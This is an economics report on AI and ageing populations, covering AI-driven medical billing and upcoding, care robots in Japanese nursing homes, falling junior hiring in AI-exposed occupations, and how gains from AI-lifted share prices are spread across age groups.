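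Company claims tend to be higher still. Axios reported on a case study of the AI scribe Suki that found revenue gains of up to $1,000 a month per provider. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) reports a company's claim that its medical coding software cut coding costs in a five-hospital system's emergency departments by more than $1 million a year. The coding software would lower the hospitals' costs, whereas Suki's revenue gains come from insurers and patients.

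### Higher bills for the same care

American doctors and hospitals can charge more for complex cases. A fuller note may justify a higher charge that the doctor would have missed before, or it may make a routine visit look more complex than it was, which is known as upcoding. The insurer pays more either way, though the distinction matters in a fraud case. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell which had happened, but insurers did not reject more claims. Aslim and colleagues argue that the extra complexity reflects real care because scribes record visits more completely. However, more complete notes could also raise the bill when the care itself has not changed.

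Insurers suspect that hospitals are using AI to upcode, or bill for more serious conditions or costlier care than is justified. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that aggressive AI-enabled coding may account for $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 3 to 15 percent of patients between 2022 and early 2025, while transfusions rose only from 0.7 to 0.9 percent.

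A fivefold rise in anaemia diagnoses with so little extra treatment is hard to attribute to sicker patients, even though not every anaemic patient needs a transfusion. The pattern does not prove that AI caused the rise, and the $2.3 billion total is only about 0.04 percent of US health spending. Most of the claims are also for people under 65, so they are weak evidence about the cost of care for older people.

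The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replies that hospital inpatients are sicker because routine cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that AI makes coding more accurate. The move to outpatient clinics cannot explain why billing intensity also rose in the clinics. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that the share of new-patient visits billed as high-intensity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. But the analysis has no comparison group, billing rules changed in 2021, and AI scribes spread widely only near the end of the period. Trilliant thinks better documentation is the more likely explanation.

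### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Technology is harder to use in care homes because so much of the work is physical. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017 and found that 26 percent used at least one robot. The most common robots monitored residents and alerted staff to falls, while others helped staff lift people or helped residents move around.

Homes that buy robots may differ from others in ways that also affect staffing. To account for this, Eggleston and colleagues used differences between prefectures in the number of robots they planned to subsidise. They estimated that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent. All of the increase came from staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. Managers at homes with robots were also less likely to report problems retaining staff.

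The size of the staffing increase is doubtful. In a direct comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 percent more staff, so the larger figures depend heavily on the subsidy method. Robots also had no significant effect on revenue growth, so homes could hardly have afforded a quarter more full-time staff. Many of the new workers probably worked short hours, though the survey did not record hours.

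Still, there is no sign that homes used robots to cut staff, although the law would have allowed it. The law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the average long-stay home had one for every 1.2 residents.

A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over time and also found higher employment and better retention where homes adopted robots. Staff shifted their effort towards tasks that need human contact. Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, but homes using robots that help residents move had more falls.

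Keeping staff and improving care help a country short of carers, but they do not reduce spending. Newer robots with more capable AI might replace more labour than the simple devices of 2017 did.

### Who keeps the savings

Suppose Medicare pays a clinic $100 for a visit that costs the clinic $90 to provide. If AI cuts that cost to $80, the clinic's margin doubles, while taxpayers and patients pay the same. If the clinic uses the time it saves to see 11 patients instead of 10, Medicare's bill rises from $1,000 to $1,100.

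The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) observes that health organisations tend to keep efficiency gains rather than pass them on to patients, employers and taxpayers. These gains do not always become profit. Sahni and colleagues describe a hospital where a virtual assistant cut calls by nearly 30 percent and managers then moved the call-centre staff to other work.

Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in the thought exercise *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect AI to raise total spending in the short to medium term, because most American providers earn a fee for each service and a few large hospital groups and insurers dominate many markets. Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of the insurer Blue Shield of California, also expects companies to use AI in their own interest, but thinks AI will eventually remove much of the administrative cost, according to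 Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

Insurers keep savings unless competition or regulation forces them to lower premiums. Patients may get shorter waits and more attention from their doctor, but they can also pay more, since more complex visits have higher copayments, as the University of Minnesota School of Public Health notes.

Taxpayers gain only if the government pays less. An interview in Medical Economics (2026) explains that this is difficult when fees reflect clinicians' time, because software may cost very little to run for each extra patient. If Medicare pays for an AI service at a rate designed for human labour, the vendor or clinic keeps most of the saving. Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* (2026) reports that Medicare has launched a pilot to test whether health technology companies can lower costs while improving care. Systems with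 fixed budgets, such as Britain's National Health Service, can limit total spending more directly, but they may use the time saved to treat people on waiting lists.

Many of those people are old, so even savings that the government captures may go back into their care. If Medicare cuts the fee in the example to $90, the clinic's 11 visits cost $990, almost as much as the original ten, because the saving has paid for one more visit by an older patient. In Japan, long-stay nursing homes are about 97 percent full, so a cheaper place is likely to go to the next person waiting.

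Budget rules can have the same effect. Savings in Medicare's hospital fund stay in the fund and delay the date its reserves run out, but they do not give Congress more to spend on schools. The debt projections that hold Medicare spending fixed during the first decade of an AI boom leave out any such growth in care. To move the money to younger people, a government would have to cut fees or cap the programme, and retirees who want shorter waits or more home care would have good reason to oppose either change.

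## Employment data: ageing as a cause of automation, and which ages lose work

Factories, like care homes, run short of workers as a population ages, and many have responded by buying robots. Ageing can therefore lead to automation, which changes who has work and at what age.

### Ageing and industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, model a firm that chooses between people and machines for each production task. Suppose a welder costs $60,000 a year and does the work of 1.5 machines, which rent for $45,000 each. Machines would cost $67,500 for the same work, so the firm keeps the welder. If a shortage of welders raises their pay to $75,000, the firm switches to machines.

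Ageing creates such shortages because people under about 55 do most manual production work. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measure the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They include years that were still in the future because a robot lasts about 12 years, so firms have to consider their future workforce. The ratio rises by 28 percentage points in the United States and 51 in Germany.

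Ageing alone explains about 35 percent of the variation across 60 countries in how many robots industry added between 1993 and 2014. The average rose from 0.9 to 5.1 robots per thousand industrial workers in the faster-ageing half of these countries, and from 0.4 to 1.9 in the slower-ageing half. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

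Richer countries tend to be both older and more automated, but the link between ageing and automation remains after adjusting for income, schooling and region. It also holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo use only the part of ageing that follows from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robot purchases could not have influenced. The estimates leave out Japan, the obvious test case, because the definition used in the official count of its robots changed.

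Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 722 local labour markets within the United States. They have no local robot counts, so they look at whether an area has any robot integrators, companies that install and maintain robots. Areas that aged faster were more likely to have them. The measure is coarse, but looking within one country avoids comparing countries with different laws and industries.

Ageing also predicts the use of other automated machinery, such as computer-controlled machine tools, but not of ordinary computers. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has more in common with office software than with a welding robot, so the robot results are weak evidence that older countries will adopt it faster.

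Ageing could raise or lower economic growth, because it removes production workers but the machines that replace them raise output per worker. In the industries best suited to robots, such as cars and electronics, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing raised productivity and lowered the labour share relative to other industries. If the same happened across a whole economy, ageing would strain payroll-funded pensions both by adding retirees and by moving income from wages to profits.

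In the model, robots that a country develops because its own workers are scarce do not reduce wages. But ageing countries also export robots, and a younger country that buys them may have no shortage of workers, so its workers can lose jobs and pay because of ageing elsewhere.

### The middle-aged workers whom robots replaced

In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots in the United States mainly replaced workers aged 36 to 55. A 45-year-old factory worker who loses a job has two decades until retirement, but many of their skills may be useful only in a shrinking industry.

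Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, track which industries American men worked in as manufacturing declined between 1980 and 2000. Among men born between 1935 and 1944, who were 36 to 45 in 1980, the share working in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points. The share in better-paid industries fell by about 2 points, while the share in worse-paid industries rose by about 9. Men born a decade later left manufacturing in smaller numbers, and about a third of the shift was into better-paid industries. Those born between 1955 and 1964, many of whom were still at school in 1980, mostly moved into better-paid industries.

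Foreign competition also closed factories in those years, so robots and computers do not explain the whole pattern. Still, the pattern shows that the same decline can do lasting harm to people in mid-career and much less to those yet to choose an occupation. Generative AI may be different, because the jobs most at risk include the entry-level jobs through which young people join a profession.

### The gap among American workers aged 22 to 25

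The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far a large language model could automate each job's tasks. Software developers and customer service staff rank high, while cleaners and manual labourers rank low.

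Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

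Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs, and base pay hardly diverged. Most of the people affected by this labour displacement were therefore never hired, rather than losing a job they already had. Sweden shows a similar pattern. According to an article in the economics magazine ProMarket, Swedish employers with high AI exposure hired fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, while separations changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish law generally requires firms to dismiss their newest staff first, so an employer that wants fewer juniors may find it easier not to replace those who leave.

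Exposure ratings measure what AI could do, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. These records distinguish automation, in which the user hands over a task, from complementary use, in which the user and the AI work on it together. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrinks steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 50. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use.

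One possible reason is that AI is best at using knowledge that people have written down, which is much of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced staff also know things that few people write down, such as which client needs a phone call. Occupations that rely more on formal education did have weaker growth among entrants, but this link disappears after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation.

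### Adopting firms in the United States and Denmark

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should cut junior hiring more than firms that do not. Hosseini and Lichtinger test this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), using online résumés and job advertisements. Their data cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They classify a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up less than 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of employment.

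Junior employment followed parallel paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9 percent relative to the others within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. The fall was steeper in occupations more exposed to AI and came mainly from reduced hiring. "Junior" refers to job rank, so the results do not correspond exactly to an age group.

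The fall began suspiciously soon, in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared and before many of these firms had advertised for anyone to install AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by tracking employment at each firm relative to the date of its first such advertisement. Junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before that date, begins to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

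They also suggest that firms cut hiring for tasks they expected to automate soon. A new employee is costly to dismiss, so a firm that expects to need fewer juniors next year has reason to stop recruiting now. If firms have overestimated AI, the decline could be temporary.

A Danish study tests the effects of adoption more precisely and finds a different result. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment, and compared changes at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with changes at those that did not.

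They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more as a result. Most users reported spending the saved time on other tasks.

Young Danes' share of employment did fall in several of these occupations. Early-career workers' share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage AI use. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged it, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that this encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, less than a quarter.

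Timing does not explain why the two studies differ, because Hosseini and Lichtinger already found a 9 percent decline by mid-2024. Their definition of adoption may explain more. A firm that recruits a specialist to rebuild its work around AI has probably gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot, although adding company chatbots and training made no difference in Denmark. Adopters in the American study are also larger than non-adopters, and their senior employment had been growing faster since 2015, so the two groups may differ in ways the comparison does not account for.

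Neither study can detect a change that affects all firms equally. If employers everywhere stopped hiring junior workers because they expected AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters would look the same, as they do in Denmark. The Danish results are strong evidence that early chatbot use did not itself reduce junior employment, but weaker evidence that AI had no part in the decline.

### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and education

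Other events also hurt young office workers at about the same time. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies cut back after recruiting heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects. The table shows their estimates of employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The estimates are based on firms that have been in the data since 2018.

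| Age | No adjustment | Interest-rate sensitivity | Remote work | Share of graduates | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −15.2 | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

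Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap for the youngest group. Some work that is sensitive to rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software and finance. Using a different approach, Hosseini and Lichtinger find no sign that junior employment at firms adopting AI responds more to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

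Over-hiring in the technology sector explains little of the gap, which is similar without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. The role of remote work is more disputed. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements and find that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring; in the payroll data, it accounts for little of that link.

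Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjusted gap is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces what graduates learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

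The timing is ambiguous too. Morgan Frank and colleagues have argued that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 points on their less exposed peers between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, returning the two groups to their earlier positions by late 2022. Exposed jobs then lost another 17 points over more than three years, which a simple correction would not explain, and the last part of that loss came while interest rates were falling.

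A more serious problem is that the gap may be much smaller outside ADP's clients. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of ADP's sample than of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found work at small or new firms outside ADP's sample.

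The Yale Budget Lab found no general disruption to the labour market in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its work as consistent with their own finding that occupations exposed to AI have not lost jobs overall. But figures for all ages are a poor test of employment among entrants, because they hold so few of the jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the payroll results monthly, reports that 22- to 25-year-olds held only 7.4 percent of jobs in the sample in November 2022.

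### Why AI complements more older workers

Older workers are more likely to hold jobs in which AI assists a person than jobs in which it replaces one. Pizzinelli and Tavares classify occupations by exposure and complementarity. Exposure is the overlap between the abilities a job requires and what AI can do, such as recognising images or understanding text. Complementarity depends on how strongly society is likely to insist that a human be in charge. It is higher in jobs that involve dealing with people in person, responsibility for serious errors, independent decisions, difficult physical settings or long training.

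Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have similar exposure to AI because all three find, read and write complex texts. Their complementarity with AI differs greatly. A law firm may let software do much of an assistant's document search, but clients still want a lawyer to take responsibility for the advice, and few people would accept a verdict from a machine.

Among Americans with the same level of education, workers over 55 are more likely than younger ones to hold jobs with high AI exposure and high complementarity. Graduates often start in exposed jobs with low complementarity and move into management or senior professional work in their twenties and thirties. Older workers' advantage therefore comes partly from having already moved up from entry-level jobs that AI may now eliminate.

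This advantage is smaller for workers with less education. At any age, most workers without a degree hold jobs with little exposure to AI, which limits both the risk and the benefit, and relatively few move into the complementary jobs. Older people are also somewhat less likely to have a degree. Among women in 2023, 47 percent of those aged 55 to 69 had one, compared with 57 percent of those aged 25 to 34.

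The older workers most at risk are those who have stayed in exposed jobs with low complementarity, such as telemarketing or routine legal support. Pizzinelli and Tavares, in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, call their share sizeable. Experience may also protect people less in occupations that employ few graduates. In those jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see exposed workers falling behind up to age 30, not just 25.

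The classification relies on judgement about what customers, courts and regulators will accept. Their current preferences could change if AI became cheaper and more reliable than the professionals it assists. AI can also complement a job without complementing every person in it, such as a manager who never learns to use the tools.

### Finding work after 55 and early retirement

Older employees lose their jobs less often than young ones but take longer to find another. Between 2010 and 2019, an unemployed American graduate under 35 needed just under three months on average to find work, while one over 55 needed about two months more. That implies a monthly chance of roughly one in three for the younger graduate and one in five for the older. Older workers also change employer, occupation and industry less often.

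Retraining pays off less late in a career. A course that costs $10,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $2,000 a year takes five years to pay for itself, which is worthwhile for a 40-year-old but not for a 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65. Employers make a similar calculation before hiring and training an older applicant. Older people who lose their jobs may therefore end up retired mainly because they have been unemployed for so long, rather than by choice.

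The spread of computers offers a precedent for AI. Pizzinelli and Tavares cite research by Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis, who found that when an occupation computerised, older workers learned the new skills more slowly, had weaker wage growth and were temporarily more likely to leave the labour force.

Payroll data do not yet show a wave of early retirement caused by AI. By June 2026, employment of people over 50 in jobs exposed to AI had changed by less than one percentage point relative to other jobs. However, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of about six points, and because it covers everyone aged 50 to 69, it could miss a rise in retirement at 62 or 63. There is also weak evidence that employment of over-50s grew more slowly in occupations with heavy use of Claude, after adjusting for how people used it. The estimate from newer usage records is too imprecise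 to confirm this.

AI could also lengthen careers. The jobs that AI complements pay more, involve less physical strain and more often allow work from home, all of which many older people value. But these jobs are also more stressful, and well-paid workers can afford to retire earlier, especially if their shares have risen. Payroll records are not enough to tell which effect is stronger, because they show that someone has left a firm but not whether the person retired, fell ill or found work elsewhere.

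### The size of the loss so far

The observed job losses fall mainly on people entering office jobs exposed to AI, which fits Sachs and Kotlikoff's 2012 model better than the newer life-cycle models. Robots, by contrast, mainly displaced middle-aged factory workers. It is unclear how much of the entrants' loss AI has caused, but it probably had some effect, because the decline is concentrated in jobs that people use AI to automate and continued long after interest rates peaked. The national survey and the adjustment for education suggest that 19 percent overstates AI's effect on the country's young workers as a whole.

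Even the full gap is small relative to the workforce. In November 2022, about 57 percent of the sample's 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed groups, and these young workers made up about 4 percent of all workers in the sample. A 21-point shortfall among them comes to less than 1 percent of all jobs. It would barely change the number of people paying pension contributions, and would affect contribution revenue even less because beginners' pay is low.

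Payroll records do not show what happened to people whom no firm in the sample hired. They may have taken less exposed jobs, joined start-ups, stayed at university or gone without work, and how much they lost depends largely on which. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed occupations. To measure the loss properly, economists would need frequent records for every worker in a country, including age and occupation. They would also need such records for Japan, Korea and Italy, where the shrinking number of young people could protect entrants, because employers compete for them, or encourage firms to automate sooner.

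The data also cannot yet separate an age effect from a cohort effect. Most people who were 26 to 30 in June 2026 had reached working age before the hiring gap opened, so their smaller losses do not show that entrants recover. People who turned 22 in 2023 will turn 26 in 2027. If the gap then widens among 26- to 30-year-olds, this cohort's early losses will have lasted into the next stage of its career. Otherwise, its members will probably have been hired later.

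## Ownership data: who holds the assets that rise with AI

Young Americans who cannot get a first office job also own very little of the stock market, which AI has lifted. Two data sources from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, show who owns it. The Survey of Consumer Finances collects data every three years on what families own and owe. The *Distributional Financial Accounts* take quarterly national totals for each kind of asset and use the survey to divide them by age, generation and wealth.

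### Wealth by age and generation

The latest survey covers 2025. The table shows median net worth (assets minus debts) by the age of the head of the family, as listed in *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026).

| Age | Median net worth, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 |
| 35–44 | $155,600 |
| 45–54 | $253,700 |
| 55–64 | $411,900 |
| 65–74 | $431,300 |
| 75 and over | $504,900 |

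US families aged 75 and older did not have the highest median net worth in several earlier surveys. Their median rose 37 percent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, while the median for families under 35 fell 23 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). Retirement accounts explain most of the rise, and the fall came mainly from lower business equity values.

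The 37 percent figure overstates what the boom did for people who were already over 75. Each survey interviews different families, and those who turned 75 between surveys came from a richer age group. In 2022, families aged 65 to 74 had a median of about $449,000 in 2025 dollars, compared with $367,300 for the over-75s. The fall among the young followed an unusual rise, and their median is still more than 80 percent above its 2019 level of about $18,000.

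Baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, head 30 percent of households and hold 52 percent of household wealth, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), a chart based on the Federal Reserve's accounts. Millennials and Generation Z head 37 percent of households and hold 11 percent of the wealth. The average boomer household therefore has nearly six times as much wealth as the average millennial or Generation Z household.

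Voronoi reports that people over 70 held 38.9 percent of household shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, up from 18.9 percent in 1990. Their holdings were worth $19.9 trillion, almost twice those of households under 55. That averages about $710,000 for each of the roughly 28 million households over 70, and about $140,000 for each of the roughly 72 million under 55. The over-70s' share has grown partly because the boomers, a rich generation, have begun to reach 70.

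These quarterly figures are less certain after 2022, because the accounts extrapolate from that year's survey and can miss changes that the 2025 survey picked up. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, by Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, uses the accounts up to the end of 2025 and finds that wealth per household has grown especially fast among under-40s since 2019. The survey data show the same pattern up to 2022, but show the youngest families losing ground after that.

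### Rich and poor within each age group

Among older families, a few very rich ones raise average net worth far above what a typical family has. In the 2022 survey, mean net worth was about $1.8 million for families aged 65 to 74 and $1.6 million for those over 75, between four and five times the medians. Under-35s are about as unequal, with a mean of $135,400 in 2025, about four times their median.

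According to *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the wealthiest tenth of boomer households held 71 percent of their generation's wealth in 2022, while nearly a third of Americans over 55 had no retirement savings. Social Security Administration figures suggest that about two in five beneficiaries over 65 get at least half of their income from Social Security, and about one in seven gets at least 90 percent.

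Shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1 percent of households, of all ages, held $25.7 trillion in shares in mid-2025, about half of the total (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*). The poorer half of households held 1.1 percent (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*).

The boom has done little to spread ownership. Only 19 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025, fewer than in 2022, but their typical holding rose 83 percent to $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Some of that rise may be because people with small holdings sold all their shares, which raises the typical holding among those who remain. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31 percent to $3.6 million (Rugaber 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group,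 Fed survey finds*), while the median for all families rose only 2 percent.

### Who gains from a 20 percent rise in share prices

American households owned $56.5 trillion of shares and mutual funds at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Households; Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares; Asset, Level*. If these holdings rose 20 percent in value, households would gain $11.3 trillion.

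The table divides this gain using each age group's share of ownership in mid-2025, with about 20 percent going to under-55s and the remaining 41 percent to those aged 55 to 69. It assumes 28 million households over 70, 35 million aged 55 to 69 and 72 million under 55. The last two columns assume that the richest tenth of each age group owns 71 percent of the group's stocks, the same proportion as the richest tenth of boomers own of all boomer wealth. The true figure is probably higher.

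| Age | Total gain | Average per household | Average, richest tenth | Average, other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and over | $4.4 trillion | $157,000 | $1.1 million | $51,000 |
| 55–69 | $4.6 trillion | $133,000 | $940,000 | $43,000 |
| Under 55 | $2.3 trillion | $31,000 | $220,000 | $10,000 |

People over 55 receive about 80 percent of the capital gains, but a rich household under 55 gains over four times as much as an ordinary household over 70. Across all ages, the poorer half of households gain less than $2,000 each on average.

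These holdings include privately owned companies, which may not rise with the stock market, and bond funds, which may not rise at all. They exclude workplace retirement accounts, where younger workers hold more of their savings. Those accounts held about $14 trillion at the end of 2025. If 70 percent of that was in shares, a 20 percent rise in share prices would add about another $2 trillion. Even if under-55s received all of that $2 trillion, they would get less than a third of the combined gain, although they head more than half of households.

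The actual boom was of similar size. Household holdings of shares and funds grew by 17 percent in 2025, including new purchases. They grew by 65 percent in the three years after the end of 2022, when they were at a low point, but by only 30 percent since the end of 2021.

AI accounts for a large but uncertain part of the recent rise in American share prices. According to Lichtenberg, seven large technology companies produced more than half of the 2025 gain in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Goldman Sachs attributed 85 percent of the index's return in early 2026 to technology shares. Not all of those companies' growth comes from AI, and their share prices reflect expected profits that may never arrive. A 20 percent rise in share prices means that people who have yet to buy get a sixth fewer shares for the same money.

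### Share ownership in Europe and East Asia

Older households in most other rich countries gain less from a share boom because they own fewer shares. Only around one in ten euro-area households owns listed shares directly. Japanese households keep about half of their financial assets in cash and deposits, and Koreans hold about three-quarters of their wealth in property and other physical assets. Most British household wealth is in homes and private pensions.

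In all these places, people around retirement age are typically much richer than people in their early thirties. But a retired couple in Rome with a flat and two state pensions gains almost nothing when American technology shares rise. Older Koreans rely on capital income about as much as older Americans do, but much of theirs probably comes from rent and interest. An AI boom would benefit these people through the market only if it raised property prices or interest rates.

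### Retirement accounts

In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), workers save in their own accounts, and their retirement income depends on how the investments perform. These plans and individual retirement accounts held $33.4 trillion at the end of 2025, according to PLANSPONSOR's *ICI Fact Book Names 2025 Market Milestones*. Total US retirement assets, which also include traditional pensions, grew 11 percent that year to $49.1 trillion.

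Workplace retirement accounts spread share ownership more widely. The richest 1 percent of households own about 12 percent of defined-contribution wealth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* percentiles and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. These households own about half of the shares held outside such plans.

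Most individual balances are still small. The average 401(k) balance at Fidelity, a large provider, rose 11 percent in 2025 to $146,400, but the median was $34,400, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard, Fidelity data show new record highs in 401(k) savings*. Some people have several accounts, so a single balance may understate their savings. Balances also grow through new contributions, so the 11 percent rise does not measure the boom's effect alone.

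Many savers own shares in AI companies without having chosen them. An index fund holds companies in proportion to their market value, so a boom in technology shares makes technology a larger part of the fund. Seven technology companies make up roughly a third of the S&P 500. 401(k) plans held $3.4 trillion in equity funds, their most common type of fund, at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body.

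The saver bears the whole loss if these shares fall. Many plans reduce the risk with target-date funds, which might hold 90 percent shares for a 30-year-old and 50 percent for a 66-year-old. Suppose a third of the shares in both accounts are in those seven companies, which then lose half their value. The 30-year-old loses 15 percent of a $20,000 account, or $3,000, and can buy cheaper shares for decades. The 66-year-old loses only about 8 percent of a $400,000 account, but that is $33,000. This saver may also have to sell some of the remaining shares soon to pay for living costs.

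Balances in individual retirement and defined-contribution accounts have already fallen once since their 2025 peak. The Investment Company Institute reports that these accounts held $14.5 trillion in mutual funds in March 2026, or 45 percent of their assets. That implies total assets of about $32 trillion, roughly $1 trillion less than three months earlier.

### Traditional pensions and public reserves

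A defined-benefit scheme promises a pension based on pay and years of service, so a share boom does not normally raise the pension. The employer gains instead, because it can contribute less, but it has to contribute more if shares fall. For teachers or police officers, that employer is the government, so taxpayers bear much of the risk. Private-sector defined-benefit schemes in Britain have mostly replaced their shares with bonds, so they have little to gain from an AI boom.

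Some pay-as-you-go systems also own shares. Japan's public pension reserve aims to hold a quarter of its assets in Japanese shares and another quarter in foreign shares. Korea's National Pension Service also holds about half of its assets in shares. It is a major shareholder in Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips used in AI data centres.

The Korean reserve is worth roughly half of GDP. If half of it is in shares, a 20 percent rise in share prices would add about 5 percent of GDP, enough to cover two and a half years of public pension spending at the 2025 level. The same gain would cover a much shorter period once the system matures and spending rises.

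A legal formula sets Korean pensions, so current retirees do not automatically receive any of this gain. The gain mainly helps younger people, because a larger reserve delays the point at which contributions must rise or benefits must fall. For the same reason, younger people bear most of the risk of a crash. Parliament could still choose to spend the gain on today's pensioners.

American Social Security's trust funds hold only government bonds, so they do not own the assets that rise with AI. AI has therefore made many older Americans richer without improving the investment returns of the public scheme on which poorer retirees depend.

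### Inheritance

Younger people eventually inherit older owners' gains, but most will no longer be young when they do. A 25-year-old in 2026 whose parents are 55 will be 58 when the surviving parent dies at 88. The money will arrive about 30 years too late to help with buying a first home or raising children. Some parents give money earlier, but those with little beyond a home and a pension can rarely afford to.

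Inheritance will also be very unequal. If all boomer households left the same proportion of their wealth, the richest tenth would leave 71 percent of the total, and their average estate would be about 22 times that of the other households.

Care costs would widen the gap. Three years in a nursing home at $120,000 a year would use up 83 percent of the median net worth of families aged 65 to 74 ($431,300), but only 7 percent of a $5 million estate. American tax law does little to offset this. Heirs pay no capital gains tax on the rise in an asset's value before the owner died, and the federal estate tax exempts the first $15 million per person.

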